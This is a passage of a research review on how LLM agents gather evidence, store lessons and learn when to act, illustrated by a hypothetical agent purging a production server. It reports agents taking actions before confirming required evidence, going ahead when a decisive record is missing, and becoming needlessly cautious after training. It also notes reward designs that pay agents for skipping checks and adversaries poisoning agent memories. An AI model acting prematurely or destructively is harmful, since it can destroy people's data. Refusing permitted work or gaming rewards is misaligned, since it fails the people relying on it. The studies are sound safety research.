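Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw both helpers' records and a reminder that a helper with few attempts might deserve more questions. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs. In most runs, they sent nearly all the questions to one helper, often the worse one.

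Early commitment does little harm in this case. Even after 25 questions to each helper, the better one would be ahead only about three-quarters of the time, and using the worse one throughout loses five correct answers on average. Early commitment is more worrying in the versions with a wider gap. When one helper was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, Qwen2.5-7B still often gave almost every question to the worse one.

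The models' difficulties were partly arithmetical. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the formula of a standard algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to each helper's success rate, as optimistic agents in reinforcement learning do. With helpers that were right 60% and 40% of the time, the model ended up favouring the worse one in 50% of runs without the formula and 23% with it. This never happened when a calculator worked out the scores. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' linear tasks, giving the agents four basic statistical tools helped them more than multiplying their budget by 125.

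*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) tested whether language models underweight rare events, as psychologists had found people do. Players chose 100 times between two options and saw what both had paid after each round. The first option always paid nothing. The second paid one point 90% of the time and lost ten points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People picked the second option 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash picked it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the prompt presented the history.

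The models and people had these similar averages but chose differently from round to round. After a loss of ten, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. Across four such tasks, they chose whichever option had just paid more in 78% to 91% of rounds, compared with 67% for people. People were most willing to take the risk again three rounds after a loss, then became warier in later rounds. A surprising result also made people more likely to switch, sometimes to the option that had just lost.

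The models relied on the latest round even when every prompt repeated the full history, which they could have used to work out the averages. An agent like this would refuse to purge right after losing a database but purge again the time after next, even if it kept complete records.

Both of those models date from 2024 and were cheap even then. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found better play in a card game with four decks. Several models came close to standard exploration strategies and learned faster than people. However, the models responded more than people did to how often a deck brought a penalty. This could lead an agent to prefer an action whose losses are rare but very large.

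### Acting when a record is missing

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied office work, which gives an agent more to investigate than two buttons do. They built 656 tasks with fictional data in areas such as customer service, healthcare and software operations. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, an agent has to look up that charge and confirm that it is a duplicate and eligible for a refund. Looking up a different charge for the same amount does not count. The researchers tested five models, each in two harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools).

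In the tasks that called for a single action, the agents made between 37% and 67% of their attempts before they had all the required evidence. The figure was 39% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Once the agents had the evidence, they nearly always acted correctly. These figures measure unsupported actions and overstate the harm, because a premature refund may still be right if the unchecked facts turn out to support it.

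To test how much the evidence mattered, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of these tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash acted less often than before, but still did so in 46.5% to 53.5% of episodes. In 65 of the 66 episodes in which an agent acted, it called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily before acting. For the purge, this would be like looking for a backup, getting no answer and deleting the files anyway.

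A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. Surprisingly, the agents acted less often, in only 6 to 10 of the 43 episodes, when the person requesting the action said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Perhaps the agents notice a claim that conflicts with the available records more easily than a gap in them. Adding irrelevant records made the agents look up about one more item per episode without clearly changing how often they acted, so more searching does not necessarily mean more restraint.

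The models could often judge an action correctly when someone else had framed the decision. Lin and colleagues retested three combinations of model and harness on single-action tasks, asking them only whether to allow, block or defer a given action. They were right at least 95% of the time, but succeeded at most 52% of the time on the same tasks when they had to investigate and act themselves. An owner who tests a model only by asking it whether a purge is safe could therefore trust the model too much.

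Other experiments had similar results. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra at low reasoning effort made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 shopping episodes, always by choosing a product for which part of the price appeared late. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

Instructions about stopping can change when a model stops without making that decision depend on the evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying sources they had judged useless. Permission to answer without evidence made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, even when a source was about to work. When a source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before getting any real result 55% of the time.

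### Useful discoveries that agents ignore

Agents can also fail to use strong evidence they already have. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them, for example in a file called solution.sh, and counted how often three models found the solution and how often they opened, ran or requested it.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
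|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday digital tasks) | over 90% | under 7% |

In 97.5% of its AppWorld runs, gpt-oss-120b read documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, when the same model found the solution, it used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. On SWE-Bench, giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them complete more tasks but use the solutions less often, perhaps because they went straight to the tool instead of looking around.

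An agent might have good reasons to leave such a file alone. It might distrust an unexplained file that supposedly contains the answer, or consider using it cheating. Engländer and colleagues' counts don't distinguish these reasons from inattention. But telling agents to explore first also raised their scores on the unaltered benchmarks by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which suggests that inattention was part of the problem.

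An agent working on a server could make either kind of error by ignoring something it has found. It may decline a purge that would do no lasting harm because it overlooked a note about a tested backup, or go ahead with a purge that destroys customers' data because it overlooked a configuration line pointing to that data. Requiring more test runs would not help in the second case, because the agent already has the fact it needs.

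### What extra checking costs

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals players have to discover. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) compared recordings of humans playing one of the games with plays by their competition entry, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The player has to make a key match a goal, and stepping on a certain tile turns the key. One turn is enough on the first level, but in 9 of 18 human recordings the player went back and turned the key again before moving on. The model did so in one of four plays.

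Turning the key again undoes the match, but it gives a second observation of what the tile does. That could have helped the model in one play, where it believed that it had "collected" the tile and walked to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened whether the model had collected the tile or turned the key, so the success was not evidence that it had collected the tile. The model corrected itself nine calls later, but a lesson written right after the success would have been wrong.

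Four plays are too few to establish a difference. A player that repeats the action half the time has a 31% chance of repeating it at most once in four plays. People may also have had other reasons for going back, such as playfulness.

It is hard to say how often the model tests its rules, because two readings of the same plays gave very different counts. Aioanei and colleagues had other language models read 50 stalled plays, and these readers found that in 11 of them the model had properly tested its rule before relying on it. In a second, blind reading of 32 of the plays, they found tests in 21, compared with 8 of the same 32 in the first reading.

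The researchers then trained the model further (fine-tuned it) on 736 replies that it had rewritten to include a check, so that it would check more. The original and fine-tuned versions each played the same 30 new games once, with 48 minutes per game.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies stating a rule that also checked it against the record | 18% | 82% |
| Median length of a reply, in tokens (word fragments) | 378 | 1,370 |
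| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |
| Games won | 22 | 7 |

The trained model checked its rules far more often and did much worse. Checking may not have caused the whole decline, since the training changed other behaviour too and each version played only once. But every training example contained a check, so the model couldn't learn when a check is worth making. In these games, a check leaves less time for later levels and a mistake wastes only a few moves, so the value of information is often low. It is much higher before a purge on the production server, where checking this often could be right.

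General advice to check also did little. At points where the model had misread its own results, Aioanei and colleagues added either five sentences of advice or a short computed note containing the fact it had missed. In one case, the model's next step matched the one taken in a successful playthrough in 1 of 16 replies without help, in none with the advice and in 8 with the note. Across whole games, however, a package that included such notes led to no detectable improvement.

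Their experiment also shows how easily a researcher could trust a remedy too soon. They returned to four points in failed plays and let the model continue from each one ten times without help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. A useless remedy tried once from one of these points would therefore have appeared to work about half the time.

### Older models and artificial tasks

Many of these results come from models that were already old in December 2026.

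| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Horowitz and Plonsky | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models such as Qwen3 |
| Choi and colleagues (choice between two helpers) | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4, GPT-5 |
| Samiei and colleagues | GPT-5 and five others |
| Engländer and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, Command A Reasoning |
| Aioanei and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed |
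| Lin and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three others |
| Liu and colleagues | 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |

None of these experiments tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of December 2026. Newer models can be far more accurate than older ones. In Liu and colleagues' nonlinear tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's median error in the estimated effects was 0.50, about ten times GPT-6 Astra's 0.05.

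Some of the weaknesses are clearly shrinking. In the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 ran a median of nine and eight controlled experiments per episode without any instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none. Premature action seems more persistent, since two fairly recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still acted early in roughly 40% to 50% of their attempts. Whether their successors do the same is an open question.

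In artificial tasks, researchers know the true rule and can calculate how much evidence was enough. On a real server, nobody could tell whether an agent that stopped after three tests had enough evidence. But random variable names and unlabelled objects prevent an agent from using the background knowledge that would let it learn a lot from a single observation.

Evidence is also unusually safe to collect in these tasks. A wasted experiment uses up budget, a bad helper gets a sum wrong, and a lost game starts again. The results can therefore show whether a model runs too few tests, but not whether it would refuse to run a test that might destroy the customers' data.

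## Tests of agent memories: single lessons and rules that wait for repetition

An agent that works for months can't reread all its past runs before each task, so many language-model agents instead keep stored lessons, which are rules they write from past runs and read before later ones. When a run ends, the program around the model sends it the transcript and outcome and prompts it to write a few sentences of advice. The program saves the reply and, without changing the model itself, adds all the saved lessons, or those that look most relevant, to the prompt for the next task.

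After its three test runs, the server agent might write "The purge command clears temporary files and leaves stored data intact." If it reads this in a new session a month later, it won't be able to tell that the rule rests on three runs, all on a test machine with read-only data disks. An agent that saves every lesson and uses it in the next run requires only one run as evidence. Some newer systems hold a lesson back until later runs agree with it.

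### How one unlucky run becomes a rule

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured what happens when a good decision turns out badly by chance. The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds. Each was a routine job, such as exporting data or sending invoices, that either of two tools could do at the same cost. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent picked the better tool because it was more reliable, but the tool failed with a temporary error.

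A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the lesson and a report of the failure, and named the tool it would call first next time. For comparison, other sessions read the same log and report, but with either an irrelevant note instead of the lesson or a lesson from a version of the run where the tool worked. Nakayashiki fixed the analysis in advance and collected about 90,000 answers from 11 models.

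Readers chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from the failure, and 0.4% of the time after reading the irrelevant note or the lesson from a success. All of these readers knew about the failure, so knowing about it was not enough to make them switch. The lesson alone wasn't enough either, because readers who saw the same lesson after a reported success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

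In one world, the better backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196. After the better tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. This is sensible advice for recovering from an error, but in the next session the agent cited it as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool. Counting that failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.7% to 84.4%, still far above the other's 53.7%. Nakayashiki prints two other lessons that also misled agents when they applied them outside their scope, though the experiment didn't measure how common this is.

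Half the logs stated that failures were independent one-off events. With those logs, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 points with the others. A reader without that statement might suspect that the failed tool is still broken. With records like those of the two backup tools, switching would make sense if the chance of this were above about 37%. But Nakayashiki told every reader that both tools were working that day and that their records had been stable for months, so such a high estimate is hard to justify.

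The lessons came from an instruction in ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. After a failure, the instruction tells the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes a cause other than luck. Nakayashiki tried two changes. One added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand. The other used a single instruction after both successes and failures and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

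| Model | ReasoningBank's instruction | With a note on judging the decision | Single instruction for all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
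| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so the table can't show whether the stronger models wrote better lessons or read them more carefully. There is some evidence that they wrote better lessons. In one world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was to be expected about once in eight runs and that future runs should keep using the same tool.

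Neither remedy helped Mistral Large 4 much. Both may also lead models to ignore real failures, which the experiment couldn't detect because every failure in it was meaningless. A model that ignored all failures would have scored perfectly, but on a real server it might keep calling a tool that had permanently broken.

Nakayashiki also tested the opposite kind of luck, in which the agent picks the worse tool and it happens to work. Lessons from these runs did almost no damage, as readers chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% with an irrelevant note. This is only mildly reassuring about the purge, because those readers could check each lesson against hundreds of logged runs, while the server agent has three runs, all of them successes, and nothing to compare them with.

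### Holding generalisations back

An agent that abandons a good tool after one bad run is being too cautious. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how often stored lessons do harm of any kind in four existing memory systems. They split each memory into single claims, removed one claim at a time, and compared the agent's later scores with and without it in five paired trials. They counted a claim as harmful if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect was below zero.

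Between 12% and 33% of the claims were harmful, depending on the system and the type of task. If no claim had any effect, only about 2.5% would look harmful by chance. Mem0, which mainly stores facts, had the lowest rates, at 12% to 13%. Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, which turn experience into general skills, had rates of 26% to 33%. Some harmful claims depended on information that the agent wouldn't have when it needed them, some didn't suit the later tasks, and others had gone out of date.

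Huang and Ma then built a system called RIKA that uses two evidence thresholds. RIKA adds a claim to the agent's prompt immediately if the environment's output directly establishes it. For example, after inspecting a database, the agent can immediately store that version 1 keeps order amounts in a column called "amount". If a claim goes beyond what the agent saw, RIKA adds it only once its net support, the number of runs that agree with it minus the number that contradict it, reaches a number *k*, normally three. If the net support later falls below *k*, RIKA removes the claim from the prompt, and it deletes the claim if the support stays below *k* for three updates in a row.

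Their worked example shows how waiting can keep a false claim out of the agent's prompt. The agent finds that finished orders are labeled "completed" and infers that every version of the database uses this label. A second run supports the claim. Then the database moves to version 2, which labels the same orders "settled", and the claim's net support drops from two to one. The claim never entered the prompt with *k* at three, but with *k* at two it would already have been there when the database changed.

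This depends on timing, though. If a third run had used version 1, the claim would have reached a count of three before the change and misled the agent afterwards. All three runs would have been on version 1, so they would have provided no evidence about the next version.

RIKA keeps a claim out of the prompt until at least three runs agree with it, so the agent can't have produced those three runs by following the claim. In that respect, the count is better evidence than a simple tally of successes. Once the claim is in the prompt, however, the agent may keep confirming it by acting on it, and RIKA's rules don't exclude those runs.

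Huang and Ma compared ways of admitting claims on a series of 40 database questions, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. A correct answer earned one point, minus a fifteenth of a point for each exploratory query, and the structure of the database changed halfway through. An agent without memory averaged 0.060.

| Rule for admitting claims | Average score | Harmful claims in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
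| All at once | 0.225 | 22.1% |
| Random choice between admitting and waiting | 0.249 | 14.2% |
| All after a net support of three | 0.265 | 5.9% |
| Direct observations at once, generalisations after a net support of three | 0.281 | 3.7% |

Waiting clearly helped, since the confidence intervals for the first and last rows don't overlap. The benefit of treating direct observations separately is less certain because the intervals for the last two rows overlap, but the average score also rose on the other two series of tasks Huang and Ma tested. Making everything wait presumably lowered the score because the agent had to rediscover facts it had already read.

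Whether to wait for repetition at all mattered, but the exact value of *k* made little difference. The score was 0.267 at *k* = 2, 0.281 at 3, 0.279 at 4 and 0.278 at 5, and the confidence intervals all overlap.

That result may not carry over to the purge, because a bad claim in this test lost at most a point on each question. The best *k* should rise with the size of the possible loss, as the number of clean runs did in the break-even calculations. Three agreeing runs may be plenty for a rule about column names but far too few for a rule about deleting customers' data, yet RIKA uses the same *k* for every generalisation.

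### Different objects, different episodes

Wang and colleagues require variety as well as repetition. Their system, EvoBelief, normally lets a rule guide the agent only if its support comes from at least two different objects in at least two separate episodes. At least one supporting observation must also be independent of any decision the rule influenced. For the purge, ten runs on one machine would count as one object, however many sessions they spanned.

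One of the test environments, ALFWorld, is a household game played in text. The agent learned with a piece of bread that cooling something requires holding it and standing at the open fridge, and later confirmed this with a lettuce. Three tasks after that, it was across the kitchen from the fridge and had to cool a mug. Following the rule, it walked to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions. The same agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug where it stood, saw that nothing happened, and was still stuck at the limit of fifty decisions. Two kinds of food were enough here because the game treats all portable objects alike.

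Across 134 household tasks, the learned rules raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. The gains were smaller when the agents could also look up past episodes. With that help, EvoBelief completed 77% of the tasks using GPT-5.4, compared with 72% for WorldEvolver, an earlier system that also learns about its environment, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

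In another environment, the agent had to discover the law relating a crystal's measured properties to the frequency at which a reactor switches on. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 ordinary versions of the task and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three other systems completed none. Each task was a single long episode, so Wang and colleagues replaced the usual count with one test, in which the system had to commit in advance to a prediction for a crystal it hadn't used to find the law. A single success is strong evidence here because the reactor switches on only within 2 hertz of the right frequency, and a wrong law would seldom give a prediction that close.

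All these results compare the complete system with other agents, so we can't tell from them how much the threshold contributed. Only one experiment tests the threshold separately. In a grid world with locked doors, Wang and colleagues let the agent use each rule after a single supporting observation. It completed 68.3% of 240 episodes, compared with 69.6% under the usual threshold, a difference of three episodes. They report this as a null result and point out that actions in this world always have the same effect. That fits the planners' proofs, in which one success is enough if effects never vary and the agent records every relevant condition.

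Being able to run experiments mattered far more. On another set of 240 episodes, the agent's success rate fell from 79% to 0.4% when it couldn't run its own tests. Without those tests, the crucial rules never gained independent support.

Where effects vary by chance, Wang and colleagues say that statistical tests should replace the counts. A purge that destroys data one time in ten would get through two runs without destroying any 81% of the time. The sequential test in the decision theory calculations took 45 straight successes to distinguish such a command from one that fails once in a thousand runs. Wang and colleagues add that experiments with costly or irreversible effects should have explicit risk limits or human approval.

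The grid world also changed without warning: after episode 20 of each series, a different key opened the door. In one series, the old rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, so the system set aside its earlier evidence, began testing again, and confirmed the new rule by episode 26. A cumulative count like RIKA's adjusts more slowly when the system can't attribute a change to a new version. A claim with a net support of ten stays in the prompt until later contradictions outnumber later confirmations by eight. Eight failures are tolerable if each one only leaves a door locked, but even one failed purge may be unacceptable.

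### What waiting costs

A rule that needs two observations takes longer to form and to replace. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two memories that differ mainly in how many observations a rule needs, using agents that trade in a simulated market. The single-evidence memory creates or changes a rule after one episode suggests it. The consolidated memory waits until two episodes suggest the same strategy under the same conditions. The table shows each memory's effect on the agent's trading score, relative to an agent that keeps nothing between episodes. In the last two rows, the market relation the agent had learned was reversed.

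| Test | Single-evidence memory | Consolidated memory |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes like the ones it learned from | −0.46 | −0.04 |
| Episodes with altered observations or opponents | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Gain after one episode under the reversed relation | +0.47 | −0.03 |
| Gain after two such episodes | +0.72 | −0.18 |

As one would expect, waiting did less damage on new episodes, and acting on single episodes helped the agent drop an outdated rule. But none of the gains after the reversal was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The test also gave the consolidated memory little time to adapt, since after one episode under the reversed relation it could delete the old rule but not yet write a new one.

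Averaged over all the tests, both memories left the agent slightly worse off than no memory did. An episode lasted only 24 market steps, so even two episodes that agreed were weak evidence about a noisy market. A repetition threshold can't make up for lessons that are mostly noise.

IBM's experience is a better argument for keeping lessons that an agent has learned only once. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that the company built into its commercial agents. The researchers tested it on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks whose results are checked automatically. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 practice runs, and the system merged them into 191 guidelines. The system recorded how many lessons were behind each guideline, and 144 of the guidelines had only one.

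| Guidelines in the prompt | Tasks completed (of 168) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8% |
| 12, from a condensed summary of the lessons | 82.7% |
| 47, each with a support of at least two | 85.7% |
| All 191 | 89.3% |

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that most of the memory's value lies in the one-off lessons. Their figures support a weaker claim, that requiring a second observation didn't help in this test and may have hurt. The 47 guidelines with repeated support provided 5.9 of the 9.5 percentage points gained. Going from 47 guidelines to 191 led to six more completed tasks, and the researchers treat differences of less than about five tasks as noise.

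A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with a selection of its guidelines. It completed 39.9% of the tasks without guidelines, 51.2% with all 199 of its own, and 55.4% with about 29 chosen for each task. The selection always included guidelines with a support of at least three and added others from similar tasks, so even this model used some guidelines that it had learned only once.

These results seem to conflict with Huang and Ma's, in which admitting every lesson immediately was the worst policy. The stakes were similar, since a bad lesson in either test only lowered the score. But the models, tasks and lessons all differed, and Jayaram and colleagues' lessons came from runs that an automatic check had marked as successes or failures, which may have left fewer bad lessons to filter out. On a production server, nobody marks the runs, and missing a time-saver does far less harm than losing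 a database.

### Confidence scores

Some systems give each lesson a confidence score instead of waiting for a fixed count. *Compiled Memory* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes one such system, Atlas, in which a new lesson starts with a confidence *c* of 0.5. Each confirmation changes *c* to 1 − 0.3(1 − *c*), which removes 70% of the remaining doubt. One confirmation raises the score to 0.85, and two raise it to 0.955. A lesson can enter the agent's instructions at 0.85, so one confirmation is enough.

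Laplace's rule also starts at 50%, but after two successes it gives only a 75% chance of a third. It takes 21 straight successes to exceed 95.5%. The two figures measure slightly different things, since Laplace's rule predicts the next run and the Atlas score concerns whether the lesson is right. An agent can trust a lesson sooner if the lesson is either entirely right or entirely wrong, as with the command that an agent suspected from the start was always safe.

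How much faster depends on how easily a wrong lesson would pass the check. By Bayes's rule, going from 50% to 85% after one confirmation is justified if a wrong lesson would pass only 18% of the time. Suppose the agent initially considers it equally likely that the purge is always safe or that it destroys data one time in ten. A purge that destroys data one time in ten would still pass each run 90% of the time, so two clean runs should raise the agent's confidence in "always safe" only from 50% to 55%. Two clean runs on read-only disks should leave it at 50%. The Atlas formula gives 95.5% in all these cases because it doesn't account for how likely the check was to catch a wrong lesson.

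The formula also multiplies the score by 0.7 for each contradiction, so a single one takes any lesson below 0.85, even after ten confirmations. Under RIKA's count, a lesson with ten agreeing runs and one contrary run would have a net support of nine and stay in the prompt. Laplace's rule would give the next run an 85% chance of success. Dropping the lesson is right if it concerns a purge, but too cautious if it concerns a web request that occasionally times out.

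Atlas's scores can still help sort lessons. Rhodes and Kang used lessons with high scores to rewrite GPT-4o's instructions for finding clauses in contracts, and its accuracy score rose from 61.9% to 70.5%. In single trials of different settings, though, twenty lessons from 400 training documents raised the score by only 1.0 point, while four lessons from 50 documents raised it by 6.7. But nobody had calibrated Atlas's scores, so an agent couldn't safely read 0.955 as a probability and compare it with a break-even failure rate.

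### A popular rule that was wrong

One of the guidelines with high support at IBM advised the agent, when data such as a long list of songs arrives in pages, to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The rule works if the agent knows the limit. In one task the agent assumed a limit of 20, while the service's default was 5. The first page held 5 items, so the agent took it for the last page and missed the remaining items. It had completed the same task without any guidelines.

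Jayaram and colleagues had expected a lesson to be safe if many runs had produced it independently. They now describe support as a measure of how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct. In the terms of the action model, the guideline left out a condition, and further runs in which the agent happened to know the limit would have raised the guideline's support without revealing the omission. Adversaries can also exploit hasty generalisation by giving an agent experiences that are accurate in one situation but harmful as a general rule.

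The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent sets a page limit itself, instead of relying on the service's default, and continues until a page comes back empty. The agent then completed the task. One recovered task would normally be weak evidence, because about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2. Here, however, the researchers could also trace the mistake step by step from the guideline to the missing pages.

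The agent would have had trouble finding the error by itself. It received five items, stopped as the rule advised, and never saw the pages that would have contradicted the rule. It could then have recorded the run as another success. AppWorld exposed the mistake by checking each result against the right answer, which a production server can't do. The pipeline couldn't mark a guideline as contradicted or out of date, and Jayaram and colleagues say they wouldn't let such a memory run unattended without a way to do so.

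## Training studies: teaching an agent when its evidence is sufficient

Training changes an agent's model rather than giving it a stored lesson to read before a task. Much of this training takes place in simulators, where the trainer knows what each action does and how much the agent could have worked out from what it has seen so far. Nobody knows either of these on a production server. Several research groups have used this knowledge from simulators to teach models when to act and how confident to be.

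### What a reward for the final result teaches

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the reward depends only on the final result. If the server agent purges without checking anything and the data survive, it gets the same reward as if it had read the configuration first. If the reward shrinks a little with each step, the agent gets a higher reward for skipping the check.

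If the purge destroys the data only once in 100 runs, a training round of eight attempts will usually contain no data loss, so most rounds would reward the agent for purging without checking.

Rewarding only correct answers also removes any reason to abstain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance then both earn nothing, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. They cite studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

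A trainer could deduct 500 points for each destroyed database. Over thousands of simulated runs, the average reward would then favour caution. But the deduction comes at the end of a run, so it doesn't show whether the agent's mistake was purging, skipping a check or misreading a file ten steps earlier.

### Rewarding the choice between looking and answering

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups, lifting one cup at a time. It has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, so the red one is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. If it is under cup 4, a reward for the final answer gives full marks to an agent that guesses cup 4 now and nothing to one that guesses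 cup 2, although both had the same evidence and made the same mistake of answering too early.

The new method scores the decision instead. The simulator has the rules of the task, so after every step it can list the arrangements that still fit what the agent has seen and compute the exact posterior probability of each answer. A second program, the teacher, uses these probabilities to compare answering now with looking further. The value of an answer is the logarithm of its chance of being right, adjusted for elapsed time and for how accurate the agent's answers have been. The value of a look is the average value of the positions it could lead to, which is a value-of-information calculation. Guessing a cup would be right at most half the time, while lifting either remaining cup reveals where the cylinder is, so the teacher almost always lifts one.

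The agent's reward depends on how likely the teacher would be to take the same action. Lifting cup 2 earns 0, and answering "cup 4" earns −7.42 even if the cylinder is there. These scores are logarithms, so the gap means the teacher is about 1,700 times as likely to lift cup 2 as to give that answer. Training samples several possible next moves from the same position and makes the better ones more likely, so it compares only choices the agent could have made on the same evidence.

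Sin and colleagues trained three small image-reading models on seven kinds of game. They then tested the models on new versions of those games (HiddenGames), on 15 unfamiliar puzzles that the agent sees through a small moving window (Pro-Worlds), and on tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding the odd parcel by weighing (RoboQuest). They counted evidence as sufficient once the most likely answer had a posterior probability of at least 95% or, in the kitchens, once the agent had seen everything the task required.

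| | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, before training | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, after training | 51% | 12% | 74% |
| Change in accuracy from answering with more evidence (percentage points) | +26.7 | +15.8 | +31.8 |
| Change in accuracy at the same level of evidence (percentage points) | −8.5 | −2.8 | +0.3 |

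Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points across the three models and three benchmarks. With the same learning algorithm but a reward for the final answer, it fell by 1.0 points. As the last row shows, the trained agents improved by collecting more evidence before they answered, not by getting better at interpreting a given amount of it.

The trained models did so mainly by acting on what they had already worked out. Before each move, the agent listed the answers it still considered possible on one line. When the evidence was insufficient and this line named several answers, untrained models still answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 0.1% to 2.2% for the trained models.

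Training also made the agents somewhat too cautious. They left 19% of HiddenGames episodes unanswered, compared with 7% before training, and almost all of these were games of Minesweeper. In many of them, the agent kept making moves that revealed nothing. An agent loses very little reward for a needless look and a lot for an early answer, so this reward suits a purge better than a web request that the agent could repeat.

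Every observation in these tasks is deterministic, so the agent gathers evidence only by ruling answers out and never has to judge whether three successes are enough. The formula for the posterior works for random observations too, so the method could train an agent to count repeated trials, but these experiments don't test that. Their 95% standard would be much too low for the purge, since a 5% chance of failure is 25 times the break-even rate.

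### Weighing a look against its price

How long an agent should keep gathering evidence depends on the resources this takes. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (February 2026), Ding, Tomlin and Durrett gave an agent estimates of its own uncertainty and let it weigh them against the resources needed to gather more evidence.

They began with a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent knows how likely the prize is to be in each box. It can pick a box immediately or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the prize by a discount γ. The best policy is to pick the most likely box if its probability exceeds γ and otherwise to check that box. Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 0.5, picking the first box is worth 0.6, and checking can't be worth more than 0.5. If γ is 0.9, checking is worth 0.86.

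Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy in 94 of 100 such puzzles when its prompt included the probabilities and it could reason in writing. The count fell to 23 when the prompt left out the probabilities, and to 20 when the prompt included them but the model could not reason in writing.

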